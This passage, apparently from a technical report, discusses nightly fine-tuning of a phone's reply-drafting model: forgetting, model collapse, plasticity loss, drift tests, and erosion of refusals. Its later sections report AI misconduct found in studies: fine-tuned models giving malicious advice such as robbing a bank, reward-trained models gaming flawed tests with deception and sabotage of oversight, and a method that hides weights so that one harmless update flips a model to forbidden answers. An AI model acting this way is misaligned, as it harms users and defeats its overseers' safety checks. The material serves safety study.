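| Qwen 0.8B | 38.0 | 59.1 | 37.1 → 37.9 | +3.0 |
| Llama 1B | 42.5 | 48.5 | 50.6 → 24.3 | −5.2 |
| Gemma 1B | 40.4 | 32.0 | 37.1 → 13.6 | −19.3 |

The data and settings were the same for all three models, but Qwen forgot nothing on average, while Gemma ended up worse than it started. So a maker can't assume that a result for one small model will hold for another.

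Arithmetic scores fell during the arithmetic training itself, even for Qwen, whose score had risen to 49 per cent beforehand, so forgetting an earlier task can't explain the drop. The training answers contained only the final number, so the models may have learned to reply immediately instead of working through the problem. When Shenfeld and colleagues fine-tuned a reasoning model on answers without the reasoning, its accuracy similarly fell, from 31.2 to 23.5 per cent, and its responses became 29 per cent shorter. A model trained on a phone every night on brief messages could plausibly become too brief in other tasks as well.

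In *When Less is More*, Zhang, Ruia and colleagues (2025) trained adapters for a Llama model with 8 billion weights, both at 16 bits and quantized to 8 and 4 bits. They report that replaying just 0.1 per cent of the earlier data raised accuracy on language tasks after mathematics training from 45 to 65 per cent. If so little replay were enough, it would help on phones. However, they ran each version only once, and they write in the abstract that quantized models need less replay but recommend more for them later in the paper. Whether quantization reduces or worsens forgetting is still unclear.

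Forgetting can be harder to notice in image models. A model may still draw the owner's dog but always in the same pose, a loss of variety known as mode collapse. Photos also take up much more space than messages. Wang, Qi and Sengupta (2025), in *Continual Learning of Personalized Generative Face Models with Experience Replay*, updated models of five celebrities' faces as new batches of photos arrived. Replaying randomly chosen old photos worked with a fairly large store, but with a small one the models still forgot earlier appearances. Choosing photos that together span the widest range of appearances worked better.

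Another way to save space is to store compressed versions of the photos. *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting and Mode Collapse in Text-to-Image Diffusion via Latent Replay* (2025), a thesis, tests this on Stable Diffusion, an image generator that works on a compact internal version of each picture. For a picture of 512 by 512 pixels, this version has 16,384 numbers instead of 786,432. After the model had learned five subjects in turn, its pictures of the first subject scored 77.59 per cent for similarity to the original photos, 14 per cent higher than the baseline methods, and the pictures stayed varied. Choosing stored examples at random worked better than choosing those most similar to the new ones. The compact versions need the same protection as the photos, because the generator's decoder can turn them back into recognisable pictures.

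### Measuring what an update has lost

To measure forgetting, the tester needs scores from before and after each update on old tasks, general abilities and the new task. For old tasks, Paula and colleagues use backward transfer:

backward transfer = the average, over earlier tasks, of (score now − score just after learning that task)

This is the last column of the table of small models above. It can be positive, as it was for Qwen, if later training helps with earlier tasks.

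Average accuracy can stay almost the same even when a model loses many answers it used to get right. In one of Cho and colleagues' experiments, average accuracy on four unrelated tests rose by 0.05 points after a model trained on medical questions, but 3.56 per cent of the answers had changed from right to wrong and 3.61 per cent from wrong to right. The team therefore also reports retention, the share of previously correct answers that are still correct. If a model had 120 answers right before an update and still gets 102 of them right, its retention is 85 per cent, even if it now correctly answers other questions it used to get wrong.

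A retention score means little without the score on the new task, because a model that learns nothing keeps all its old abilities. Cho and colleagues measured both scores while training a Qwen model with 1.7 billion weights at different learning rates. Each row is the average of two runs.

| Learning rate | Change on the new task, in points | Retention on other tests, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0000001 | +12.0 | 97.0 |
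| 0.0000003 | +3.3 | 94.7 |
| 0.000001 | +10.5 | 89.6 |
| 0.000003 | +9.7 | 82.2 |
| 0.00001 | −2.1 | 32.9 |

The lowest rate was best on both measures, so the faster updates lost old abilities without doing better on the new task. The +3.3 is very uncertain because the two runs differed widely. These rates were for training every weight, and adapters usually need higher ones. In a separate experiment with the 4-billion-weight model, the highest rate in the table produced the gain of almost 28 points on the same task. A maker has to find a suitable rate for its own model and adapter.

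The KL divergence from the base model is easier to check because it needs no correct answers. In Paula and colleagues' study, versions that had moved further from the base model tended to be less accurate, with a correlation of −0.68. The correlation was −0.85 in one task order but only −0.29 in the reverse order. They also measured only the first token after each prompt, so a harmless change in how the model starts its answers could look like serious drift. A sudden jump in divergence is a reason to run fuller tests, but not to reject the update automatically.

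For the reply-drafting phone, a practical set of tests would include:

- **Old habits:** the loss on older messages that the phone has never trained on, along with drafts for some of them.
- **General ability:** retention on a few hundred short questions from the maker, covering facts, arithmetic, summaries and other languages the owner uses.
- **New learning:** the loss on recent held-out messages, and the owner's blind choices between drafts.

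If the base model answers 200 of the maker's questions correctly and the updated model's true retention is 95 per cent, the measured figure will usually fall between 92 and 98 per cent. That is precise enough to detect a large loss but not a small one. Refusals and the model's ability to keep learning after many updates need separate tests.

### A first choice for the reply-drafting phone

The best starting point for this phone is a LoRA adapter trained on new and old messages together, with a KL penalty to protect general abilities. Self-distillation did worse than ordinary fine-tuning on a model of this size, sparse memory needs a different model, and EWC discards information that the phone can easily keep as text.

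Each night, the phone would train on the day's 30 messages and 30 randomly chosen older ones. Random choice should be good enough because the phone has space for years of messages, which avoids the problem Wang and colleagues found with small stores of photos. The phone would also penalise changes in the model's predictions on about eight general texts, which the maker generated with the base model and shipped with the phone, but it would not train on them as new material. The number of general texts follows Marek and colleagues' usual ratio of one replay example to four new ones.

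Training on the old and new messages with their context takes about 18 minutes on the iPhone. If each general text has 256 tokens, the penalty should add less than two minutes. If an owner doesn't want the phone to keep old messages, it could still use the general texts, but on their own, these would protect the owner's earlier habits much less.

Nobody has published a test of this combination over months of nightly updates on a phone. The maker should compare it with a simpler plan, which is to discard the adapter once a month and train a new one from the base model on all of that month's messages. Three passes over 90,000 tokens would take about 50 minutes at the same speed. Because the adapter trains on the whole month's messages together, later training can't erase what it learned from the early ones. The monthly adapter would be slower to pick up new habits, but retrieval can supply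 recent messages in the meantime. If the nightly version doesn't produce clearly better drafts, the maker should choose the monthly one.

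## Slow drift over many updates

Starting a fresh adapter every month removes any damage that has built up in the old adapter's weights, but it doesn't protect against changes in the messages the phone trains on. A phone that keeps updating one adapter is exposed to both problems. A model can drift because the owner's life changes, because its own drafts get back into the training data, or because the network becomes slower to learn. Another problem is that models on different phones gradually diverge, even if they were identical when they left the factory.

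### When the owner changes

Chen and colleagues point out that new events, concepts and ways of using words appear all the time, so no training set stays complete. Data about one person also goes out of date. An owner who moves from a bar job to a law firm will start writing longer and more formal replies, and the model should adapt to the change.

The difficulty is telling this apart from damage, and the frozen base model can help. Suppose the phone keeps some January and June messages out of training and measures the average loss on them:

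| Model | January messages | June messages |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| January adapter | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| June adapter | 2.9 | 2.8 |

The base model's loss is 0.4 higher on June's messages than on January's, so the messages themselves must have changed. The June adapter has adjusted to the change, since it predicts June's messages better than the January adapter does, but it has become worse at predicting January's. That matters only if the owner still writes to somebody the way they did in January, which the phone can check by scoring recent messages to old friends separately.

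### When the model trains on its own drafts

When a phone's model trains on drafts that it wrote and the owner sent unedited, it is training on its own output. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, studied this process over several generations of models and called the result model collapse. At first, the models lose rare kinds of output. Later, their output has little variety and little resemblance to the original data.

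They trace this to three sources of error: a finite sample misses things, a model may be unable to represent its data exactly, and training is imperfect. The finite sample is the main one. Suppose the owner uses a certain phrase in one message out of 50, and the model has learned to use it at the same rate. A batch of 60 drafts has a 30 per cent chance of not containing the phrase. If the next model learns only from a batch without the phrase, it has no example to learn it from.

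A bell curve shows how fast variety can disappear. Take a model that consists of only a mean and a variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean. In each round, it generates *n* numbers, and a new mean and variance are fitted to them by maximum likelihood, which chooses the values that make those numbers most probable:

new variance = sum of (number − new mean)² ÷ *n*

The new mean lies at the centre of the sample, so the numbers are on average slightly closer to it than to the old mean. The expected variance therefore shrinks by a factor of (1 − 1/*n*) in each round:

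expected variance after *t* rounds = original variance × (1 − 1/*n*)^*t*

With 100 numbers per round, an average of about 37 per cent of the variance is left after 100 rounds. A few runs with unusually high variance raise this average, and the typical run ends with about 13 per cent.

Dividing by *n* − 1 instead of *n* removes the bias, so the expected variance stays constant. But Shumailov and colleagues prove that the variance in any one run still goes to zero eventually. In this example, the typical run would have about 36 per cent of its original variance left after 100 rounds.

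If just 10 of the 100 numbers in each round are real data, freshly sampled from the original curve, the expected variance settles at about 95 per cent of its true value.

Shumailov and colleagues found something similar in a language model with 125 million weights. They fine-tuned it on encyclopedia text, then trained each later version on text generated by the one before. Later versions became worse at predicting real articles when training included none of the original text, but the decline was minor when each round included a random 10 per cent of it. They generated the text by searching for highly probable continuations, which probably removed rare wording faster than ordinary random sampling would.

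Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, replied that these experiments mostly discarded the old data. They trained a series of small language models on children's stories. Errors rose each round when each model's stories replaced the previous data, but stayed level or fell when they added the new stories to everything collected so far, including the originals. Generating more synthetic text without keeping the originals slowed the decline but did not stop it.

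They also give a proof for a simple linear model. If data are replaced, every round adds about the same amount of error, so the total grows without limit. If data accumulate, the error added in round *i* is proportional to 1/*i*², so the total stays bounded, because the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ... never exceeds 1.65. Their image models did less well than this suggests. Even with accumulated data, pictures of faces slowly got worse and lost details such as glasses.

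Other researchers doubt that keeping real data is enough to prevent model collapse. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites work in which models still collapse when trained on a mix of real and synthetic data, and an argument that accumulating data only delays collapse. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a result in which as little as 0.1 per cent synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows.

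Part of this disagreement is about the word "collapse". In their proof, Gerstgrasser and colleagues use it to mean errors that grow without limit. Errors can stay bounded and still be larger than necessary. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that a model trained on accumulated synthetic data can end up worse than one trained on the real data alone. The comparison with real data alone is more useful for a phone, which can usually leave its own drafts out of the training data.

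Restarting from the base model at each update does not prevent drift. In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) had two models with 7 billion weights write 50,000 passages in each of ten rounds, and trained a fresh copy of the base model on each new set. Among other things, they measured how consistently sentences with similar meanings had similar structures. For unfiltered text, this score rose to 0.47 by the third round, then fell to 0.31 by the tenth. Someone testing only the first few rounds could have mistaken the start of the decline for progress.

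They also tried keeping 70 per cent of the passages in each round. This sustained the score when they kept the passages from which a larger model could best recover the information, but not when they chose at random. A phone has no larger model, but it has a better filter, because its software has a record of where each word came from. It can skip unedited drafts and, in edited ones, compute the loss only on the words the owner typed.

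This still misses one route, because people may pick up phrases from the drafts and type them themselves. Comparing the owner's current messages with some from before the phone began drafting would show how far their style has moved towards the model's, although it couldn't prove that the drafts caused the change. The general texts in the plan for nightly updates are safer, even though a model wrote them. They come from the frozen base model, so errors can't build up from one round to the next.

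### When a network stops learning well

A network can also lose plasticity, its ability to learn new things. This is different from forgetting, since a model could retain everything it had learned and still be slow to learn something new.

*Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) showed that networks can gradually lose their ability to learn. The networks were trained on a long series of image tasks, such as telling cats from houses and then stop signs from school buses. The tasks did not get harder, so a falling score meant the network was learning less well. Early on, networks classified up to 88 per cent of test images correctly. By the 2,000th task, many did no better than a linear model, which has no hidden layers.

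The same thing happened with a simulated four-legged robot that had to relearn how to walk whenever the floor friction changed. It did worse after each change. Even with constant friction, a standard training method eventually left it unable to walk. Many of the network's units had become almost inactive. Penalising large weights helped, and so did randomly reinitialising a small fraction of little-used units. Adam, the optimizer from which AdamW derives, made the problem worse.

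Researchers took longer to find out whether language models have this problem. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained models with 5 million to 314 million weights on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens of each, and repeated the cycle up to 48 times. After each cycle, they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, measured how quickly its loss fell, and discarded the copy.

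Every model eventually became slower to learn Vietnamese, although the effect was small enough that differences between the training languages often hid it. Larger models lasted longer. The team fitted a formula for when the decline begins:

number of 5-billion-token tasks = 0.000013 × (number of weights)^0.8269

For a model of three billion weights, the formula gives about 890 tasks, or 4.5 trillion tokens. The reply-drafting phone's longest nightly routine processes 95,400 tokens, so it would take more than 100,000 years to process that many. This estimate extrapolates to a model about ten times as large as any in the experiment, and the formula applies to training every weight, so we can conclude only that the amount of text alone is unlikely to be the problem.

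The maker's training is a more plausible cause. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues found the same decline in models trained on all eight languages mixed together, without any abrupt changes. They cite earlier research in which models with a billion weights became harder to fine-tune after more than 2 trillion tokens of pretraining. For the phone's model, 4.5 trillion tokens would be 1,500 per weight, and makers sometimes train small models on far more than that. A phone model may therefore have lost some plasticity before anyone buys the phone.

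There is no reliable internal warning sign yet. The weights tended to grow, some units became inactive, and some attention heads spread their attention over almost all tokens or concentrated it on very few, but none of these measures tracked the decline in every model. *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning* (Ren, Deng and colleagues, 2026) suggests another sign, based on the final layer, which turns the model's internal state into token scores. Error signals have to pass back through this layer to reach the rest of the network. During long training, it can become worse at transmitting the signals that a new task needs, and restoring it recovered part of the lost ability. An adapter that leaves this layer frozen should avoid that change.

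*Safe Context Switching for Agents in the Wild* (2026) reports that, after just three tasks, an ordinary adapter relied on a few dominant directions of change and left most of its capacity unused, so later tasks were likely to overwrite earlier ones. A larger adapter does not necessarily solve this. In the theoretical model in *A Dynamical Theory of LoRA in Continual Learning* (2026), raising the adapter's rank, which makes it larger, at first improved learning of a second task but also increased forgetting of the first.

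*Simple Recipe Works* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. A robot model with 7 billion weights and a LoRA adapter kept learning new tasks well through trial and error. The paper's explanation is that the adapter's roughly 100 million weights were more than enough to hold what 50,000 practice runs could teach it. None of this evidence comes from an adapter trained every night for a year.

The phone can use the Vietnamese method to test for the problem directly. The maker ships 60 messages in an invented style. Every few months, the phone trains a copy of its current adapter and a new adapter on these messages for the same number of steps. It then compares their losses on a few more messages in that style and deletes both test adapters. At 100 tokens a message, this takes two or three minutes. If the new adapter learns clearly faster, the phone should retrain its personal adapter from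 scratch. This completely restores the adapter's original capacity because the base model has not changed.

### Why the comparison must stay fixed

A phone that compares each version only with the one before can miss drift, whatever its cause. Suppose a model answers 80 per cent of the maker's test questions correctly, and the phone accepts any update that scores no more than half a percentage point below the previous version. Forty updates that each lose half a point would all pass, and the score would fall to 60 per cent. If the phone instead compares every update with the reference release, it accepts the first update at 79.5 per cent and rejects the second at 79.0.

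Ren and colleagues describe how such losses can build up inside a model. In what they call a collision, a few examples conflict strongly with something the model already does, and the model's confidence drops sharply. In erosion, many examples each conflict slightly, and the effects add up in the same direction. Filtering out extreme examples helped against collisions, but such a filter could pass every example that contributes to erosion.

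If each new drug only has to be "not much worse" than the last approved one, quality can slide from one approval to the next. Drug regulators call this problem bio-creep. In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated approval rules for medical software that keeps changing and found that a rule comparing each proposal with the latest approved version was prone to bio-creep.

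Comparing each update only with the first version is not enough either, because a later update could undo improvements made since release. Repeated testing also makes it more likely that a bad update will pass by chance. If a test wrongly passes 5 per cent of bad updates and a phone proposes 40 of them, there is an 87 per cent chance that at least one gets through. Feng and colleagues greatly reduced the slide, without blocking many useful updates, by using rules that limited errors over the whole series of approvals. However, the researchers assumed a stable group of patients and a steady supply of new cases with known answers, and a phone that drafts replies has neither.

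The phone therefore needs two fixed comparisons. It should compare general abilities and safety behaviour, which can also erode gradually, with those of the reference release. The reference release never learned the owner's habits, so for those the phone can use Guo and colleagues' forgetting measure, provided it tests the current version and the best earlier one on the same saved messages. It should exclude messages that reflect habits the owner has since dropped, and retest the version in use from time to time in case a bad one passed by luck.

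When the maker issues a new base model, the standard for measuring drift has to change. The maker should compare the new reference release with the original one as well as with its predecessor. Otherwise, drift can continue from one release to the next.

### Counting changed decisions

Like average accuracy, the number of requests a model declines can hide changes in individual cases. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, propose a simple statistic that reveals them:

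drift = the probability that two versions choose a different outcome for the same request

Drift here is the share of test requests whose outcome changes between two versions of the model, where an outcome is a type of response, such as answering, declining or asking for help. For example, if the phone runs 200 test requests through both versions, each might answer 180 and decline 20. But if the new version answers four requests that the old one declined, and declines four that the old one answered, eight outcomes have changed and the drift is 8 ÷ 200, or 4 per cent. Someone then has to look at those eight requests, because some of the changes may be improvements.

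Abbas and colleagues define the statistic for consecutive versions, but the phone should also calculate it against the reference release. A drift of 1 per cent at each of 40 updates could mean that the outcomes of the same two requests keep changing back and forth, or that 40 per cent of all outcomes now differ from the tested version.

Abbas and colleagues acknowledge that the statistic misses changes in the content of an answer. If the old version drafts "See you on Thursday" and the new one drafts "See you on Tuesday", the measured drift is zero because both versions answered. Only the phone's separate check of names, dates and amounts could catch the change.

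Randomness can also produce a false alarm. A model that draws its words at random may answer a request one time and decline it the next, with no update in between. The phone can avoid this by always choosing the most probable token during the test. It can also run the old version twice and measure how often the two results differ. If they differ for 3 per cent of requests, a measured drift of 4 per cent is weak evidence that the update changed the model's behaviour.

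### Phones that grow apart

A phone maker needs to measure and correct drift on each phone. With a million phones, it also needs to know how far the models have diverged from one another. Nobody appears to have published such a measurement for personal generative models.

The drift statistic can be used to limit how much two phones differ without comparing them directly. If one phone's outcomes differ from the reference release on 4 per cent of the test requests and another's on 5 per cent, the two phones can differ from each other on at most 9 per cent, because wherever they disagree, at least one must also disagree with the reference. Each phone can run the maker's fixed requests locally and report only the result, so no messages or adapter weights need to leave the phone.

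Even one number says something about a phone's owner, and the maker can blur it. Suppose each phone answers a single question: has your drift passed 5 per cent? Half the phones, chosen at random by their own software, report the truth. The rest report yes or no by the toss of a coin. The share of phones that report yes is then:

reported share = ½ × true share + ¼

If 27 per cent of 10,000 phones answer yes, the true share is about 4 per cent, with a margin of error of just under 2 percentage points. The maker can't tell whether any particular yes is true. This protection weakens if a phone draws new random numbers every night, because its average answer would gradually reveal the truth. The phone should keep giving the same randomised answer until the maker asks a new question.

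These reports can help find the cause of drift. If drift rises on nearly every phone after a change to the training software, the software is the likely cause. If it rises only among phones set to one language, the tests or the replay texts may cover that language poorly. Small groups need care because a report on, for example, the only three Icelandic speakers with a certain phone model gives them little anonymity. Phones that are switched off or fail to report can also bias the results, because they may be the ones with the most problems.

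To study drift more closely, the maker could recruit volunteers who agree to share their messages, train hundreds of adapters from the same reference release, and read the drafts they produce. This would show which kinds of owner change the model most and which tests detect the change. The maker could then add those tests to the fixed requests that every phone runs.

No fixed set of test requests will catch every change, though. If the model on a phone has learned to give curt replies only to the owner's sister, it will pass all of the maker's tests, because none of the requests comes from her.

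## How updates weaken a model's safety behaviour

The maker trains the model to decline dangerous requests, but nightly training can weaken that behaviour even if everything the owner writes is harmless. An owner who sees a curt draft to a sister can correct it, but may never find out that the model has stopped declining dangerous requests, because most people rarely make any. On a phone that drafts replies, those requests can also come from other people. A stranger might ask for the code the owner's bank has just sent, or a friend might ask how to forge a doctor's note.

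### Harmless training and refusals

Qi, Zeng and colleagues gave an early demonstration in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023). They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and a Llama 2 chat model with 7 billion weights on public collections of ordinary instructions and answers, making one pass through the data. They gave each model 330 harmful requests, 30 in each of 11 categories, and had GPT-4 rate the answers for harm from 1 to 5. The table gives the percentage of answers with the worst rating before and after training.

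| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (general instructions) | 5.5 → 31.8 | 0.3 → 16.1 |
| Dolly (general instructions) | 4.5 → 23.9 | 0.6 → 12.1 |
| LLaVA-Instruct (questions about pictures) | – | 0 → 18.8 |

Requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning got through more often than others after every kind of training, so an overall refusal rate can hide a category where the model has almost stopped refusing. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally weakened safety further. This is a problem for phones, because their limited memory favours small batches and adapters usually need higher learning rates than full training.

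Qi and colleagues suggest two causes. The model may forget its safety training, as it forgets other things, or there may be a built-in tension between being helpful and being harmless. Ordinary instruction data consists almost entirely of requests that get an answer, so training on it reinforces answering. The owner's sent messages are similar, since they are mostly replies to messages the owner chose to answer.

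### Newer and smaller models

Those results concern models from 2023, and the Llama runs changed every weight. For newer models with LoRA adapters, the evidence is mixed.

Training on harmless data can weaken a model's safety behaviour. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained adapters for three models on four harmless datasets in turn: general instructions, school mathematics, medical questions and reading comprehension. At each stage they gave the model 520 harmful requests and used Llama Guard, a safety classifier, to judge the answers. Averaged over the stages, a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion weights gave unsafe answers to 36.7 per cent of the requests, a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion to 44.2 per cent and a Qwen3 model with 4 billion to 16.6 per cent. Before training, the first two had given unsafe answers to about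 2 and 3 per cent of such requests. *RefusalGuard* (2026) also reports that training an adapter on school mathematics substantially weakened safety in a Gemma model with 2 billion weights, though less than training on harmful data did.

By contrast, *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a Llama model with 3 billion weights refused 95 per cent of harmful requests after harmless LoRA training, up from 82 per cent. In *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) gave another Llama model of that size a single gradient step on harmless examples, and its share of safe answers hardly changed.

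The order of the training data can affect a model's safety as much as the data itself. In one of Bach and colleagues' comparisons, a Llama model trained on a random fifth of each batch gave unsafe answers to 31.9 per cent of harmful requests. When the team swapped the mathematics and medical stages, the figure was 7.8 per cent. Testing one sequence of updates therefore tells a maker little about how safe the model will be after another owner's sequence.

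The amount of training probably explains part of the disagreement. One night's 30 messages are closer to the single gradient step, while a year's messages, about 11,000, are closer to the 15,000 general instructions that Bach and colleagues started with. The decline may also be sudden. Bach and colleagues cite earlier research in which random changes to a model's weights left its refusals intact until the weights had moved a certain distance, after which the refusals collapsed. If training has the same effect, a phone's model could pass its safety tests for months and then fail them badly after another ordinary update.

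Leaving the weights unchanged doesn't entirely remove the problem. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) compared assistants that remember their users with the same models without memory. The assistants with memory complied with harmful requests more often in most categories, even though nobody had planted anything in their records. Detailed records of past conversations weakened safety the most, while more abstract summaries had a smaller effect. A phone that relies on retrieval therefore also needs safety tests with the owner's records in the prompt.

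Even counting refusals is harder after personal training. *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026) tests a Qwen model with 3 billion weights on 420 harmful requests and on 350 harmless ones that check whether it refuses too much. A language model grades the answers, because a search for set phrases misses refusals in fine-tuned models, and how many it misses depends on the model's style. For example, a phone's model that has learned its owner's writing style might refuse with "nah, not doing that", which a search for "I cannot" would count as a harmful answer.

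### When narrow training changes conduct broadly

An update can also make a model behave harmfully while it still refuses dangerous requests. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that contained a security hole. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

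In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI repeated and extended the experiment. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, such as health, law and car maintenance, and give each question a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. They fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each set of answers and tested the copies on 44 unrelated prompts. They counted a response as misaligned if it showed an intent to harm or control people, or promoted something illegal or unethical.

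Training on wrong answers in any of the fields produced broad misalignment, while training on correct answers produced none. When asked for quick ways to make money, a copy trained on bad car-maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong advice, so the more harmful examples are also harder to filter out by eye.

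The effect doesn't need a large model or a large adapter. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) cites experiments that produced it in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, in one case with an adapter of rank 1, the smallest possible. It also notes that an affected model can still refuse direct harmful requests. Such a model could therefore pass a safety test made up only of those requests.

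Testers look for misalignment by asking a model the same open questions many times. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) samples 50 answers to each of eight questions and counts those that meet two score thresholds. Such rates are hard to compare across studies. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that the rate for identical answers shifts substantially with a different judge or threshold, and that it doesn't separate misalignment from a general loss of ability. The paper's benchmark compares each fine-tuned model with its base model and with a copy trained on matched harmless data. A phone maker could sensibly use the same design.

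#### Why it happens

The leading explanation is that the model already represents something like a villainous character, which further training can activate. Wang and colleagues broke down GPT-4o's internal activity into 2.1 million features and looked for those that became more active after training on bad answers. They found a "toxic persona" feature that was active in every misaligned model they examined. Increasing its activity in the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and reducing it in the misaligned copies suppressed the bad behaviour.

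Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found features of this kind in four models with public weights. Adjusting a single feature in a well-behaved model caused up to 62 per cent of its answers to be misaligned. The team searched a million web documents for text connected with these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. On this account, a gradient step that makes bad car advice more likely does so partly by strengthening a character who gives bad advice about everything.

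Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced the effect but found it very sensitive to superficial properties of the training data. They also found that the internal changes earlier studies had linked to the effect did not consistently accompany the bad behaviour. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* treats it as an open question why the effects of narrow training spread so widely. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, used a model's internal activity before fine-tuning to partly predict how well its answers to particular questions would hold up. If this works on small models, a maker could use it to choose test questions before release.

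#### What it means for a device

An owner's ordinary messages are probably a weak trigger for broad misalignment. When Wang and colleagues trained on human-written text, broad misalignment appeared only if the trained model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. A few white lies in an owner's messages are also very different training data from 6,000 consistently wrong answers.

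Devices that learn from rewards may run a greater risk. Wang and colleagues produced emergent misalignment in a reasoning model by rewarding bad advice, without showing it any examples. When they let a model exploit flawed tests on real programming tasks, deception and sabotage of oversight increased, though the model did not become broadly misaligned. A robot or assistant that trains on its own measure of success could face the same risk if that measure is wrong often enough.

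Researchers also disagree about how easily further training can reverse the damage. Wang and colleagues report that training on 200 harmless examples completely suppressed the misalignment caused by insecure code. Rao and colleagues found that such rapid recovery largely disappeared once they controlled for response length. Until this is settled, a maker shouldn't count on the next week's harmless messages to repair a bad adapter, and deleting it is more reliable.

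### Which harmless examples do the damage

Bach and colleagues asked whether some harmless examples are worse for safety than others. For each example they measured the size of its gradient, meaning how hard the example pulls on the weights:

gradient size = √(sum of the squared slopes for all trainable weights)

The first experiment compared three ways of picking 3,000 examples from the general instructions: taking those with the largest gradients, taking those with gradients closest to the median, and sampling at random. The Qwen2.5 model gave unsafe answers to 18.4 per cent of harmful requests after training on the examples with the largest gradients, 12.7 per cent after training on the random sample, and 5.8 per cent after training on the examples near the median. The three methods ranked in the same order for the Llama model.

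They then applied the method to the full sequence of four datasets, choosing a fifth of each batch, and compared it with other defences. The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers, averaged over the four stages.

| Training method | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 36.7 | 44.2 | 16.6 |
| Random fifth of each batch | 31.1 | 31.9 | 11.8 |
| KL penalty | 33.5 | 43.6 | 17.8 |
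| EWC | 17.4 | 40.2 | 14.1 |
| O-LoRA | 16.5 | 23.3 | 6.8 |
| Moderate gradients | 10.2 | 18.3 | 6.0 |
| Low gradients | 8.4 | 13.3 | 3.0 |

Training on low-gradient examples preserved safety best. Task performance was 0.8 to 1.9 points lower than with moderate-gradient examples. Compared with ordinary training on all the data, it was about one point higher on Qwen2.5, two points higher on Qwen3 and two points lower on Llama. None of the methods kept the two larger models close to their original rates of 2 or 3 per cent.

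Gradient clipping, which shortens large steps but keeps every example, did not have the same effect, and Qwen2.5 still gave unsafe answers 31.2 per cent of the time. The team argues that high-gradient examples pull the model back towards its behaviour before safety training. After training on them, its predictions were indeed closer to those of the earlier version. The evidence from the direction of the gradients is weaker, with correlations of 0.18 to 0.41.

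The most important finding for a personal model is that the high-gradient examples had ordinary content but short answers. These answers averaged 11.5 tokens, compared with 54.6 in the moderate-gradient group and 201.7 in the low-gradient group. The models had learned to give long answers, so training on a short one required a large correction.

The owner of the reply-drafting phone writes messages like "running late, sorry". Much of what makes them personal, including their brevity, differs from how the base model writes, and such differences produce large gradients. A strict filter could therefore remove the habits the phone is supposed to learn. The published method also ranks examples only against others in the same batch. On a phone, it would keep 6 of the day's 30 messages, but if all 30 are terse, all 6 might fall in the range that did damage in the experiments.

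The method made training take 1.5 times as long on a data-centre processor, because it computes a separate gradient for each candidate. The extra time is manageable for a few dozen messages. A maker could first use the method to check whether the owner's most distinctive messages are also the ones that weaken refusals.

### What tests before an update cannot show

Testing a model's outputs before release can't establish whether it will stay safe once owners start training it, because two models can give identical outputs and respond very differently to the same update.

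A model with two weights and output *f* = *w*₂ × *w*₁ × *x* shows why. In both versions below, the weights multiply to 1, so the two versions give the same output for every input. Each then takes one gradient step on the input *x* = 1 with a target of 0, using a learning rate of 0.01 and a loss of half the squared error, ½*f*². The slope of the loss is *f* × *w*₂ for *w*₁ and *f* × *w*₁ for *w*₂.

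| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| *w*₁ and *w*₂ | 1 and 1 | 10 and 0.1 |
| Output before the step | 1 | 1 |
| Slopes for *w*₁ and *w*₂ | 1 and 1 | 0.1 and 10 |
| Weights after the step | 0.99 and 0.99 | 9.999 and 0 |
| Output after the step | 0.98 | 0 |

The update hardly changes Version A, but it makes Version B give 0 for every input, including inputs unrelated to the update. Before the update, no amount of testing on inputs could have distinguished the two versions, but inspecting their weights would have revealed the difference.

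Bakman and colleagues prove that an aligned model can lose its alignment after a single update on harmless data. They call a model aligned if it never gives an answer from a list of forbidden ones, and robustly aligned if that remains true after one gradient step of any size on a given set of examples. Their proof inserts a matrix and its inverse between two neighbouring layers of a network. The two cancel out, so every output stays the same, but the gradients change. With the right matrix, a single step on harmless data makes the network give a chosen forbidden answer. The number of forbidden answers a network can hide this way can grow in proportion to its number of hidden weights.

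They also demonstrated the effect in language models, using versions of a 3-billion-weight Llama model and a 7-billion-weight Mistral model that they had deliberately made fragile. The table gives the percentage of safe answers to a standard set of harmful requests before and after one training step on different kinds of harmless data.

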